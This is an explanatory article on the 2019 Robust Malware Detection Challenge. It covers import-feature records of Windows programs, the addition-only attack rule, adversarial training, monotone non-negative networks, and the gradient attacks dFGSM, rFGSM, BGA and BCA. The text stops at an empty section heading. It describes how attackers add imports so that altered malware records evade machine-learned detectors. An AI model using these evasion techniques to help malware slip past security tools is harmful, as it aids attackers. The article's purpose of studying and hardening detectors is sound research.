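# The 2019 Robust Malware Detection Challenge on Windows import features

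## What the challenge asked of its entrants

The Robust Malware Detection Challenge was a public contest on the weak points of machine-learned malware detectors. It ran in 2019 as part of the first Workshop on Adversarial Learning Methods for Machine Learning and Data Mining, at the data-mining conference KDD. Abdullah Al-Dujaili and Una-May O'Reilly organized it after working on the problem together at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab sponsored the cash prizes. The detectors in the contest classify a Windows program only by the functions it imports from other software.

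The contest had two tracks. In the defense track, entrants submitted a neural network that classifies programs as malicious or benign. In the attack track, they submitted records of known malware that they had altered to try to get a detector to classify them as benign. An altered record that is misclassified this way is called an adversarial example. Entrants did not know which detectors or attacks their submissions would face.

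The organizers and the winning team together wrote the fullest account of the contest, *The Robust Malware Detection Challenge and Greedy Random Accelerated Multi-Bit Search* (Verwer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2020). The paper reports that an ordinary neural network correctly classifies 90% or more of unfamiliar programs from their imports alone, but catches less than 10% of malware once an attacker is allowed to alter the malicious records.

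Most research on adversarial examples had dealt with images, where an attacker can shift every pixel slightly and still have a valid picture. A list of imports does not allow slight shifts, since a function is either on the list or not, and the program behind the list still has to work. The organizers wanted to draw attention to this discrete, constrained version of the problem. They also wanted both sides to prepare independently and then meet. An earlier pair of contests from another MIT group had invited attacks on image classifiers that the group itself had built, so only the attackers competed. Verwer and colleagues believed theirs to be the first contest in which attackers and defenders both did. (It is easy to confuse with the AICS 2019 malware classification challenge, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory organized and to which Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Enhancing Deep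 Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware*, responded.)

### From a Windows program to a row of bits

Windows programs use the Portable Executable (PE) file format, which covers .exe and .dll files among others. A program rarely contains all the code it needs. To open a file or show a dialog box, it calls functions in separate libraries, many of which come with Windows, and it lists those functions in import tables inside the file. According to Microsoft (2002), an executable stores all the data for these tables in one section. When the program starts, Windows reads the tables, loads the libraries and fills in the memory address of each function. Because the list is stored in the file, software can read it without running the program, which is useful when the program may be malware.

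A year earlier, the organizers had devised a way to turn such lists into numbers, described in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018). Using LIEF, a library that parses executables, they found 22,761 different imported functions across their files. They represented each file as a row of 22,761 bits, one per function, with a 1 if the file imports that function and a 0 if it does not. Each bit is an import feature, and the whole row is the file's record. The record does not include how often the program calls a function, in what order or with what arguments, and it includes none of the program's own code.

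The example below uses five real Windows functions instead of 22,761 so that it fits on the page. The malicious program is invented.

| Windows function | Purpose | Original record | Altered record, legal | Altered record, illegal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CreateFileW | opens or creates a file | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CryptEncrypt | encrypts data | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| WriteProcessMemory | writes into another program's memory | 1 | 1 | 0 |
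| PrintDlgW | shows a print dialog | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GetOpenFileNameW | shows an "open file" dialog | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The legal alteration adds two imports one would expect in an office program. The illegal one also removes an import the malware presumably needs.

### Why attackers could only add

The addition-only rule let an attacker change 0s to 1s in a malware record but never 1s to 0s. Verwer and colleagues justify it by explaining that nobody had the programs' source code, and without it nobody could establish whether removing an import would break the malware. Adding an import should leave a program's behavior unchanged, because a program can list a function and never call it. Nobody was required to confirm this, since entrants altered records and did not have to build working programs to match.

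Al-Dujaili and colleagues write the set of legal versions of a record $x$ as

$$S(x) = \{\bar{x} \in \{0,1\}^m : x \wedge \bar{x} = x\},$$

where $m$ is the number of features and $\wedge$ is a bit-by-bit "and". The condition $x \wedge \bar{x} = x$ means that every 1 in the original is still a 1 in the altered record $\bar{x}$. Each 0 in the original can stay or flip, so the number of legal versions is 2 raised to the number of 0s. The five-bit record has three 0s and therefore eight legal versions, counting the unaltered one. A real program that imports 100 functions has $2^{22{,}661}$.

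The rule sets no limit on how many bits an attacker may add. In work on images, a cap on the size of the change usually keeps the altered picture looking like the original. Here, however, a record of all 1s is a legal version of any malware in the collection, even though a program that imports every known function would be odd.

The challenge left benign records unchanged. The organizers assumed that nobody has a motive to disguise a harmless program, since its developer does not want it flagged as malware. Al-Dujaili and colleagues noted one exception, in which a malware author might craft misleading benign programs and slip them into a detector's training data. They left this attack, known as poisoning, for later work, and the contest did not include it.

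### What entrants received and what they sent back

The data covered 34,200 files, which the organizers had drawn from a malware collection and from download sites and labeled with the help of commercial virus scanners. Defenders trained on 15,200 malicious and 15,200 benign records, and attackers worked on another 3,800 malicious ones. These sizes match the 2018 experiment, in which Al-Dujaili and colleagues used 19,000 files of each kind and set aside a fifth for testing. That split left 15,200 of each kind for training and tuning, and 3,800 malicious files for testing. The organizers probably reused it for the contest.

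Entrants could get the data by email, as records rather than programs. The README of ALFA-group's *Robust Malware Detection Challenge*, the code repository of the organizers' research group at MIT, gave practical instructions. Each defender submitted one file containing a trained model. The organizers accepted only neural networks, on the grounds that these dominate research on adversarial examples. The network could have any design that accepted a record of the right length and had two outputs, one for benign and one for malicious. Each attacker submitted one file of altered records, ordered by a supplied list so that a given row corresponded to the same piece of malware in every submission.

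The repository also contained a training program, several ready-made attack methods and a demonstration detector. That detector was a natural model, trained only on unaltered records, but the README told attackers that their targets would be "adversarially trained models", which are networks hardened against altered records. The supplied detector was therefore the wrong kind of model to practice on. The instructions suggested that attackers first train a robust model of their own and then craft their records against it.

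### Counting misses and false alarms

The contest calculated its scores from three measures. Suppose a detector receives 100 malicious and 100 benign records and flags 90 of the malicious ones and 20 of the benign ones.

The detector's evasion rate is the share of malicious records that it classifies as benign. In this example it is 10% (10 out of 100) before anyone has altered a record. An evasion rate includes malware that the detector would have missed anyway, so the rate for an attack means little without the rate for unaltered records. The false-positive rate is the share of benign records that the detector flags, here 20%.

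The F1 score combines both kinds of error. It is the harmonic mean of precision (of the records flagged, how many are malicious: 90 out of 110) and recall (of the malicious records, how many the detector flags: 90 out of 100). With TP for malware caught, FP for benign records flagged and FN for malware missed,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} = \frac{180}{180 + 20 + 10} \approx 0.86.$$

If an attacker then alters the malicious records so that 60 of them evade detection, the evasion rate rises to 60% and F1 drops to 80/160, or 0.50. The false-positive rate stays at 20% because the benign records have not changed.

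The evasion rate ignores false alarms, so a useless detector that flags everything gets a perfect 0%. On equal numbers of malicious and benign records, that detector would still have an F1 score of 0.67. F1 also depends heavily on the mix of records. If the detector in the example were tested on 10,000 benign records instead of 100, with the same rates of error, it would flag 2,000 of them and its F1 score would fall from 0.86 to about 0.08. A contest score on a balanced set is therefore a poor guide to how the same detector would perform on an office computer, where nearly all files are harmless.

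### What the attacker knows

How often an attack succeeds depends on what the attacker knows about the target. For example, a very simple detector could score the same five-function record by adding up points: +1 for CryptEncrypt, +2 for WriteProcessMemory, −1 for PrintDlgW, −2 for GetOpenFileNameW and 0 for CreateFileW. It classifies a program as malicious if the total is above zero. The original record scores 2, so the detector flags it.

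In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target model. Here the attacker reads the points and adds the two dialog functions, which lowers the total to −1, so the attack works on the first attempt. A neural network has no such list of points, but an attacker with access to its weights can compute how changing each bit would affect the output, which serves nearly the same purpose.

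In a blind attack, the attacker prepares the record without access to the target, even to query it. Of the eight legal versions of the record, three score zero or less, so an attacker who picked one at random would succeed three times in eight. Entrants could improve on guessing by training their own detector, running a white-box attack on it and hoping that the altered records would also fool the real target, which researchers call transfer. Many other studies of malware evasion give the attacker more access than entrants in the attack track had. The detector's internals stay hidden, but the attacker can submit a version, see the verdict and try again.

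### Training against the worst case

The defense that the organizers had in mind was adversarial training, in which the detector trains on malware records that a search procedure alters afresh at each step. Both the 2018 paper and the account of the contest state it as a min-max problem, a formulation that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had used for image classifiers:

$$\theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\bar{x} \in S(x)} L(\theta, \bar{x}, y) \right]$$

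In the formula, $L$ is the loss, which is small when the network gives the right label a high probability and large when it does not. With the usual logarithmic loss, the loss on a malicious record is about 0.11 if the network gives it a 90% chance of being malicious, and about 2.3 if the network gives it a 10% chance. $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights, and $y$ for the true label, 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. The inner maximum is the current network's highest loss on any version of the record in $S(x)$, the set of legal versions. In the five-bit example, the version with both dialog functions added has the highest loss. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average of these highest losses over $\mathcal{D}$, the population of programs and their labels. The outer minimum is taken over the weights, and $\theta^*$ stands for the weights that make this average as small as possible. Without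 the inner maximum, the formula describes ordinary training.

Taken literally, the formula would let an adversary alter benign records too. The version that Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained with does not. It works on small batches of $s$ records, of which the first $r$ are malicious:

$$\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{s} \left[ \sum_{i=1}^{r} \max_{\bar{x}^{(i)} \in S(x^{(i)})} L(\theta, \bar{x}^{(i)}, 1) + \sum_{i=r+1}^{s} L(\theta, x^{(i)}, 0) \right]$$

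At each step, the program reads a batch and alters its malicious records to raise the current network's loss. It then combines the altered records with the unchanged benign ones and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss on the mixture. Because this changes the network, the alterations that worked before may no longer be the ones that raise the loss most on the next batch.

No computer can go through $2^{22{,}661}$ versions of a record to find the inner maximum, so adversarial training has to rely on a search procedure, called the inner maximizer, that finds a bad version in reasonable time, though not necessarily the worst. The version it finds has a loss at or below the true maximum, so a detector trained with a weak inner maximizer can reach a low loss and still be vulnerable to a better search. Al-Dujaili and colleagues cite Danskin's theorem, which implies that, if the loss is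 smooth, an adjustment that lowers the loss at the true inner maximum also lowers the worst-case loss. For approximate maxima, they could point only to good experience with continuous inputs such as images. Whether it would carry over to bits had to be tested by experiment.

The repository invited participants to write their own inner maximizers and plug them into the training program. An inner maximizer can also be run against a finished detector to produce altered records, which an entrant could submit to the attack track. A team that followed the suggested route could therefore use the same search procedure in both tracks.

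### The announced scoring and the reported scoring

The README and the 2020 paper describe the contest differently. According to ALFA-group's README, the organizers would attack each submitted detector with a set of methods, using files they had held back, and compute its F1 score under the most damaging attack. They would test each set of altered records on a single secret model and report the evasion rate. Verwer and colleagues write instead that the organizers tested the submitted attacks and detectors against each other. They report that nine teams took part and that the organizers had four sets of altered records and five detectors.

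The announced and reported rules test a detector in different ways. Under the announced rules, the organizers have the model file and can mount white-box attacks, but only with methods they chose. Under the reported rules, rivals attack without seeing the model, though they may have invented better methods. A detector could do well under one set of rules and badly under the other. The difference is even larger for an attack. An attack on a single secret model can succeed through a lucky or well-informed guess about that model, while an attack on five detectors does better if its records evade several kinds.

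The organizers seem to have tested the detectors on both their own held-back malware and the competitors' altered records. TU Delft's *Victory at the Robust Malware Detection Challenge* credits the university's winning team with the most robust detector on both. Verwer and colleagues also report results for standard white-box attacks on every submitted detector, alongside the results of the blind matches. They do not say which model, if any, served as the secret one, and TU Delft describes the attack track only as a test on competitors' detectors, so that is probably how the track was run.

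The paper also gives the criterion for ranking the attacks, the "largest smallest evasion rate". Each attack's score is its lowest evasion rate against any of the detectors, and the attack with the highest score wins. Suppose one attack gets 40, 30 and 2 records out of 100 past three detectors, and another gets 6 past each. The second wins, with 6 against 2, although the first got four times as many records through in total. This criterion favors consistency, and a single very strict detector can decide the ranking.

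The workshop's page, *Robust Malware Detection Challenge*, names Laurens Bliek, Christian Hammerschmidt, Azqa Nadeem and Sicco Verwer as winners of the attack track. It lists the same four as winners of the defense track, along with a second team of Changming Xu, Ananditha Raghunath, Steven Jorgensen and Karla Mejia. TU Delft's announcement says its team won both tracks but doesn't mention that it shared one. Verwer and colleagues report that their own detector had the highest F1 scores overall, and that the organizers declared a second one, NNNN, a joint winner because so few altered records got past it.

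## What can be proved when features can only be added

According to Verwer and colleagues, the entries NNNN and NNWC used only non-negative weights so that an added import should never make a file look less malicious. A short proof shows that, against a detector with this property, an attacker who may only add imports can do no better than leave the malware unchanged. But the proof relies on a condition on the output layer that non-negative weights alone do not meet, and the detector cannot use some of the best evidence that a file is harmless.

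### The records within an attacker's reach

If the record $x$ has $k$ unset bits, the set $S(x)$ of legal versions has $2^k$ members, since the attacker can flip or keep each unset bit. Al-Dujaili and colleagues illustrate this with three features, so that each record is a corner of a cube. From the malware record [1,0,0], with two unset bits, an attacker can reach four corners: [1,0,0], [1,1,0], [1,0,1] and [1,1,1]. From [0,1,1], the attacker can reach only two, [0,1,1] and [1,1,1]. For malware with 100 imports, the set has $2^{22{,}661}$ members, a number with 6,822 digits.

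Both sets in the small example include [1,1,1]. An attacker can reach this record of all 1s from any malicious file, so a detector that classifies it as benign has an evasion rate of 100% against an attacker who knows this. Each added feature also leaves the attacker with a smaller subset of the versions that were reachable before. From [1,1,0], only [1,1,0] and [1,1,1] are reachable, and both were already reachable from [1,0,0].

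### Why the best attack changes nothing

Write $x \le \bar{x}$ if no bit of $x$ is larger than the same bit of $\bar{x}$. For records of 0s and 1s, this is just another way of saying that $\bar{x}$ is in $S(x)$. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, define a monotone detector as one whose malice score $f$ satisfies

$$x \le \bar{x} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \le f(\bar{x}).$$

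Suppose the detector flags a file when its score reaches some threshold $t$. Take a malware record $x$ and any legal version $\bar{x}$. If the detector flags $x$, then $f(\bar{x}) \ge f(x) \ge t$, so it flags $\bar{x}$ as well. If it does not flag $x$, the malware already evades detection without any changes. The worst-case evasion rate is therefore the share of malware with $f(x) < t$, which is the detector's ordinary miss rate.

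If a monotone detector misses 5 of 100 unaltered malicious files, no addition-only attack can get more than those 5 past it. An attacker who alters all 100 may get fewer through, since the additions can push some of the 5 over the detection threshold. This limit holds for any number of additions, even for a white-box attacker with unlimited computing time. A monotone detector can still be bad at catching malware, since a detector that flags nothing is also monotone.

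*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the same property to logs of what a program does while it runs, instead of lists of imports, so that a new line in the log can only raise the estimated probability of malware.

### Building the property into a network

Each neuron in an ordinary network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones alone. For the first layer,

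$$h_j = \sigma\Big(\sum_i W_{ji}\,x_i + b_j\Big),$$

where $W_{ji}$ is the weight from feature $i$ to neuron $j$, $b_j$ is the bias and $\sigma$ is the activation function. If an attacker changes $x_i$ from 0 to 1, the sum changes by $W_{ji}$. When that weight is zero or positive, the sum cannot fall, and if $\sigma$ never decreases (ReLU does not), neither can $h_j$. The next layer then receives inputs that have stayed the same or risen, and the same argument applies to it. If every weight in the network is non-negative, a single output neuron at the end can only stay the same or rise.

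The biases can have either sign, but the last one has to be negative. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, explain why using a simple detector that computes a weighted sum $w^\mathsf{T}x + b$ and flags the file if the result is at least zero. With non-negative weights, $w^\mathsf{T}x$ is never negative, so the detector can clear a file only if $b$ is below zero. A file is then classified as benign unless it has enough incriminating features. Training needs one extra step, which resets any negative weight to zero after each adjustment.

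Fleshman and colleagues write that it is enough to constrain the final layer and its inputs. That protects against an attacker who can only raise the values entering the last layer, but an attacker who adds imports changes the inputs to the first layer. A negative weight in an earlier layer could let an added import deactivate a neuron whose activation indicated malware. For import features, the simple proof requires the constraint on every layer, which is how Fleshman and colleagues say they implemented it.

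A non-negative network can still learn from combinations of imports. For example, a neuron that computes $\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is active only if the file has both imports. But the network cannot learn a rule with an exception. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, gives the general form of such a rule, which is that a file with features A and B but without C is malware. An attacker can defeat this rule by adding C to the file.

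### The second output neuron

All of this assumes a single output neuron. The README of ALFA-group required two, followed by a function called LogSoftmax, which turns the two outputs into the logarithms of two probabilities. Call the benign output $z_0$ and the malicious one $z_1$. The probability of malware is

$$p = \frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_0} + e^{z_1}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_0)}},$$

which depends only on the difference between them. With non-negative weights throughout, an added import can raise both outputs, and nothing prevents it from raising the benign one more. Suppose PrintDlgW feeds directly into the outputs, with a weight of 1 to the malicious neuron and 3 to the benign one. Both weights are positive, yet adding PrintDlgW lowers $z_1 - z_0$ by 2 and makes the file look more harmless.

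With two output neurons, restricting the output layer to non-negative weights accomplishes nothing by itself. Adding the same large enough number to both weights leaving each hidden neuron makes all the weights positive without changing the difference between each pair, so the probabilities stay the same. Fleshman and colleagues cite a more general proof by Chorowski and Zurada that a non-negative network trained with softmax has an equivalent unconstrained form. Their own malware detectors avoid the problem because they have only one output neuron.

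To find the missing condition, let $v_{1j}$ and $v_{0j}$ be the weights from hidden neuron $j$ to the malicious and benign outputs, and $c_1$ and $c_0$ the two biases. Then

$$z_1 - z_0 = \sum_j (v_{1j} - v_{0j})\,h_j + (c_1 - c_0).$$

No $h_j$ can fall when the attacker adds an import. The difference cannot fall either if $v_{1j} \ge v_{0j}$ for every $j$, meaning that each weight into the malicious neuron is at least as large as the corresponding weight into the benign one. A larger total is not enough. In a network without hidden layers this condition is also necessary, because the attacker could lower the difference by adding any feature that violated it. A network with hidden layers might violate it and still be monotone if other neurons always rose enough to compensate, but that would be hard to establish from the weights.

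The easiest way to satisfy the condition is to set all weights into the benign neuron to zero, so that its output is constant. The contest's rules allowed this, since entrants could design their own networks. It is unknown whether NNNN and NNWC did something similar. Verwer and colleagues write that any addition raised the malicious score in both, but they had no code or extensive details to publish. The reported results are consistent with that claim, since the standard white-box attacks did not increase the amount of malware that either entry missed.

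### Evidence the detector has to ignore

The simple detector from earlier gives +1 for CryptEncrypt, +2 for WriteProcessMemory, −1 for PrintDlgW, −2 for GetOpenFileNameW and 0 for CreateFileW, and flags any file with a total above zero. The negative points are reasonable because programs that open dialog boxes usually have a person using them. A monotone version has to replace the negative points with zeros. The five invented records below all include CreateFileW.

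| File | Other imports | Ordinary detector | Monotone detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware A | WriteProcessMemory | 2, flagged | 2, flagged |
| Malware A, altered | WriteProcessMemory, GetOpenFileNameW | 0, missed | 2, flagged |
| Malware B | CryptEncrypt, WriteProcessMemory | 3, flagged | 3, flagged |
| Malware B, altered | CryptEncrypt, WriteProcessMemory, PrintDlgW, GetOpenFileNameW | 0, missed | 3, flagged |
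| Harmless debugger | WriteProcessMemory, GetOpenFileNameW | 0, cleared | 2, false alarm |

The ordinary detector classifies all the unaltered programs correctly, but an attacker can alter both pieces of malware to get past it. The monotone detector catches every version of both, but it wrongly flags the debugger, a programmer's tool that legitimately writes into another program's memory. Raising its threshold so that it flags only totals above 2 would clear the debugger but also let malware A through.

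The altered malware A and the debugger have identical records, so no detector that uses only these five bits, monotone or not, can flag one and clear the other. The same conflict arises whenever a harmless program imports everything that some piece of malware imports. Part of the loss in accuracy therefore comes from the threat model, which lets an attacker imitate such a program without penalty.

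Against a worst-case attacker, monotone detectors as a class in fact give up nothing. Take any detector with score $f$ and define a second one whose score is

$$g(x) = \min_{\bar{x} \in S(x)} f(\bar{x}),$$

the lowest score an attacker can reach from $x$. Because the sets nest, adding an import leaves fewer versions over which to take the minimum, so $g$ cannot fall and the second detector is monotone. With the same threshold, it misses exactly the malware that the first would miss under the best possible attack. And since $g(x)$ is never above $f(x)$, it raises no false alarm that the first does not. So for every detector there is a monotone one with the same worst-case evasion rate and no more false alarms.

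For the ordinary detector in the table, this second detector flags nothing, because no file scores more than 3 and adding the two dialog functions takes 3 points off. The ordinary detector likewise offers no protection under attack. But the argument proves only that a suitable monotone detector exists. Computing $g$ exactly for a large neural network would generally be infeasible, and training a non-negative network may not produce a detector as good. The ordinary detector can also catch much more malware when nobody is attacking.

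### What the restriction cost in 2018

Three studies from 2018 measured the loss on unaltered files. They used different data and different kinds of detector, so the rows below are not comparable with one another.

| Study and detector | Measure | Unrestricted | Non-negative or monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kouzemtchenko, Android features | false-positive rate, at a miss rate of 6.29% | 0.21% | 0.75% |
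| Fleshman and colleagues, MalConv network on raw bytes | accuracy | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| Fleshman and colleagues, six-byte sequences | accuracy | 95.5% | 91.1% |
| Incer and colleagues, mixed Windows features | malware caught, at about 1% false positives | 74.6% | 61.9% |

The Android result looks the most favorable. Kouzemtchenko used DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 apps, of which 5,560 are malicious. It has 545,333 yes-or-no features, but the average app has only 48 of them. The network had two hidden layers and followed an earlier design by Grosse and colleagues, who had evaded theirs by switching on features one at a time. The same attack got 96.7% of malware past Kouzemtchenko's unrestricted copy and none past the non-negative network. The count evidently excludes malware that the network missed anyway. Both networks missed the same share of unaltered malware, but the non-negative one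 raised more than three times as many false alarms, about 750 per 100,000 harmless apps instead of 210.

Kouzemtchenko also tried to recover some accuracy by penalizing negative weights during training instead of forbidding them. The best network trained this way did worse than the strictly non-negative one on every measure. One possible reason is that a small negative weight, which adds little to the penalty, can have a large effect if a later layer multiplies it by a large positive one.

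Fleshman and colleagues trained on 2 million Windows programs and tested on 80,000. One of their detectors looks for particular six-byte sequences in a file. Inserting the 41 most benign-looking sequences got all malware past the ordinary version. The non-negative version was immune, but it missed 11.5% of unaltered malware, while the ordinary version missed 1.3%. By the proof above, 11.5% is also its worst-case evasion rate, compared with 100% for the ordinary version. Precision hardly changed, so nearly all of the lost accuracy came from missed malware. Fleshman and colleagues consider this better for a security product than more false alarms, which vendors want to avoid. Their spam filters lost more accuracy than their malware detectors, falling from 96.5% to 82.6% on emails from 2006 and from 99.7% to 93.6% on emails from 2007.

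Their other detector, the MalConv network, shows how the premise of the proof can fail unnoticed. The attack added an unused section to each malicious file and filled it with bytes chosen to look benign. It got 95.4% of 1,000 files past the ordinary network and 0.6% past the non-negative one, where Fleshman and colleagues had expected zero. MalConv reads a fixed length of about 2 million bytes and pads shorter files with a special value. Malicious files in the training set tended to be shorter, so the network had learned to treat padding as weak evidence of malware. Adding bytes displaced some of the padding and so removed some of that evidence. Random bytes worked as well as carefully chosen ones. The contest's import records have no padding, but the guarantee there also applies only to changes in the features, not to changes in the file itself.

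Incer and colleagues came closest to the contest's setting, since their features included imports. They used 1.1 million programs that people submitted to the scanning service VirusTotal between 2011 and 2014. Their detectors were collections of decision trees, which can also be monotone. They trained on 500,000 scans from before a given date, tested on the 40,000 that followed, and averaged the results over five dates. They call the drop of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. The drop reflects both the monotonicity constraint and the loss of about half of the 200,000 features, because Incer and colleagues removed from the monotone detector those that an attacker could easily change in both directions, such as the network addresses a program contacts.

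Incer and colleagues point out that a program's author can easily stop listing a function in the import table and load it while the program runs. To fit the model, they therefore merged the two kinds of import into one feature. The contest's records cover only the import tables, so the same change would turn a 1 into a 0. Incer and colleagues also kept some evidence that a program is harmless. Their feature for a trusted digital signature is 1 if the signature is missing, so a program with the signature scores lower. An attacker can remove a trusted signature but not forge one, and so can't lower the score by changing this feature. Imports can't be used as evidence in this way, because anyone can add any import.

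They also tested a compromise that flags a file if either an ordinary or a monotone detector does. On one of the dates it caught 73% of malware with 1.1% false positives, close to the ordinary detector alone. The monotone half caught 56%, and no permitted change could reduce that figure, but an attacker might evade the other detections. The monotone detector alone had caught 62% at about the same false-positive rate, so the compromise guaranteed less detection but caught more unaltered malware.

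None of these guarantees extends to new malware. The monotone detector caught 62% of malware in November 2013, just after its training period, but 36% of the malware that arrived around June 2014.

### Why adversarial training carries no such guarantee

An adversarially trained detector can still use features that suggest a file is benign, and it may become hard to evade in practice. But the inner maximizer may miss the version of a record with the highest loss, so the loss it finds is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and a guarantee would need an upper bound.

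A small network is enough to mislead a search. Let $a$ and $b$ be two imports that a piece of malware lacks, and suppose that its score depends on them as follows, with a score above zero meaning malware:

$$s = 1 + a + b - 4\max(0,\, a + b - 1).$$

The unaltered record scores 1. Adding either import alone raises the score to 2, but adding both lowers it to −1, which evades the detector. A search that adds one import at a time, and only if the score falls, would therefore add nothing. The gradient (the rate at which the score changes with each bit) does not help either, since it is +1 for both imports at the unaltered record. Training with such a search would record a loss of 0.31 for this malware, while the worst version has a loss of 1.31. The drop to −1 comes from the weight of −4, which a non-negative network could not have. Better searches would find this pair, but a file with 100 imports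 has about 257 million pairs of missing imports, and the harmful combination may involve many more than two imports.

Kouzemtchenko found a real case of a misled search while testing distillation, another defense, which trains a network on the output probabilities of an earlier one. The distilled network seemed to resist the attack, but it misclassified 95.3% of the altered records that Kouzemtchenko had prepared against an undefended network. Records that could fool the distilled network still existed, but its gradients no longer led the search to them.

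Training can still provide a provable guarantee for a network that is not monotone, by computing an upper bound on the network's loss over a whole set of alterations. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) describes this as strictly harder than adversarial training without a proof, and keeps false positives low by covering only small changes to a file. The contest set no limit on additions, so a proof for one of its detectors would have to cover every version of a file that additions can produce, up to the record of all 1s.

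## The organizers' 2018 experiment against known models

The organizers based the contest on their own experiment. Al-Dujaili and colleagues wrote four inner maximizers for import records, trained a detector with each, and ran every method as a white-box attack on every detector. The most robust detector missed at most 7.0% of malware under any of the four, but it missed 35.0% under an older attack by another group.

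### Turning a gradient into added imports

All four methods start from the unaltered malware record and use the gradient of the loss, which can be computed for all 22,761 bits in one forward and backward pass through the network. The gradient describes the effect of increasing a bit slightly, but a bit can only be 0 or 1, and the methods differ in how they handle this.

dFGSM adapts the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack on image classifiers. It treats each bit $x_j$ as a number that can take any value from 0 to 1. At every step $t$, it raises the numbers with a positive gradient by a small amount $\epsilon$ and lowers those with a negative gradient by the same amount:

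$$x_j^{t+1} = \Pi_{[0,1]}\left(x_j^t + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j^t}\right),$$

where $\Pi_{[0,1]}$ resets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. After the last step, dFGSM rounds numbers above a fixed threshold up to 1 and the rest down to 0 (the "d" is for deterministic rounding). The threshold is 0.5 by default in the published code, ALFA-group's *robust-adv-malware-detection* (2018). The method then sets all the malware's original imports back to 1. If the result has a lower loss than the unaltered record, it returns the unaltered record instead. Al-Dujaili and colleagues used 50 steps of 0.02, just enough to take a bit from 0 to 1.

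rFGSM takes the same steps but rounds at random, with a separate threshold between 0 and 1 for each bit. A number that ends at 0.3 becomes a 1 in 30% of cases, whereas dFGSM would always make it 0. One piece of malware can therefore yield different altered records even if the network has not changed.

Both methods pass through records that no program could have, such as one with 0.4 of an import. Verwer and colleagues point out that the loss at such a point may poorly approximate the loss after rounding. The formula also lets the values for the malware's own imports fall toward 0 until the final step restores them, so later gradients may be computed at a record the attacker is not allowed to submit.

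The other two methods, bit gradient ascent (BGA) and bit coordinate ascent (BCA), move only between legal records. BGA flips every bit for which

$$(1-2x_j)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j} \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert\nabla L\rVert_2}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

The factor $(1-2x_j)$ is 1 for an unset bit and −1 for a set one, so the left side is the estimated gain in loss from flipping the bit. The right side is the root mean square of all $m$ gradient components. BCA flips only the bit with the largest estimated gain. After each step, both methods restore any original import they have removed. They return the record that had the highest loss along the way.

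### The searches on five bits

To illustrate these rules, suppose the simple five-function detector converts its total $s$ into a probability of malware, $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The unaltered record has a total of 2, which gives a loss of 0.13.

| Function | Bit | Gradient of the loss | Estimated gain from flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| CreateFileW | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CryptEncrypt | 0 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| WriteProcessMemory | 1 | −0.24 | 0.24 |
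| PrintDlgW | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| GetOpenFileNameW | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

BGA's threshold is 0.17. Two functions exceed it, WriteProcessMemory and GetOpenFileNameW. BGA flips both, then restores WriteProcessMemory because the malware had it from the start. The total is now 0, which is low enough to evade the detector, and the loss is 0.69. At the next step all the gradients are about four times as large, but so is the threshold, so PrintDlgW again falls below it and BGA never adds it.

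dFGSM does better on this example. It raises both dialog functions by 0.02 at each of the 50 steps, rounds them to 1 and reaches a total of −1, with a loss of 1.31. No legal version has a higher loss. rFGSM ends at the same record.

BCA can get stuck on an import the malware already has, because its published rule takes the largest gain over all features instead of only those the malware lacks. Here, WriteProcessMemory and GetOpenFileNameW tie for the largest gain. If BCA picks WriteProcessMemory, it removes the import and then restores it, which leaves the gradient unchanged, so it makes the same choice at every remaining step. If it picks GetOpenFileNameW first, it gets stuck on WriteProcessMemory one step later. How often this happened on real records is unknown.

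None of the four methods would find the harmful pair of imports $a$ and $b$ from the earlier example, in which adding either one alone makes the file look more malicious. The published code has an option to start from a random legal version, which might help, but Al-Dujaili and colleagues always started from the unaltered record and left the effect of the starting point for later work.

### The older attack from Android malware

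For comparison, the organizers included a method from *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016). The method attacks Android detectors by adding entries to an app's manifest, a file that declares things like the permissions the app needs. At each step, it calculates how fast the detector's benign output would rise with each feature the app lacks, then adds the feature with the highest rate. It stops when the detector classifies the app as benign, when it has reached its limit on changes, or when no addition seems to help. Grosse and colleagues used it to get up to 85% of malicious apps past their own detectors.

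Al-Dujaili and colleagues set this method apart from theirs because it raises the benign output instead of the loss. The difference may be smaller than it sounds. Let $p_0$ and $p_1 = 1 - p_0$ be the probabilities the network gives to benign and malicious. The loss on a malicious record is $-\log p_1$, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j} = -\frac{1}{p_1}\frac{\partial p_1}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{p_1}\frac{\partial p_0}{\partial x_j}.$$

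The factor $1/p_1$ is positive and the same for every feature, so both gradients rank the features in the same order. The choice of target affects the order only if the attack uses the network's raw scores before they are converted to probabilities. Grosse and colleagues define the outputs as probabilities. Under that definition, their method is nearly BCA restricted to missing features, so it can't get stuck on an import the malware already has.

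### Six detectors and five attacks

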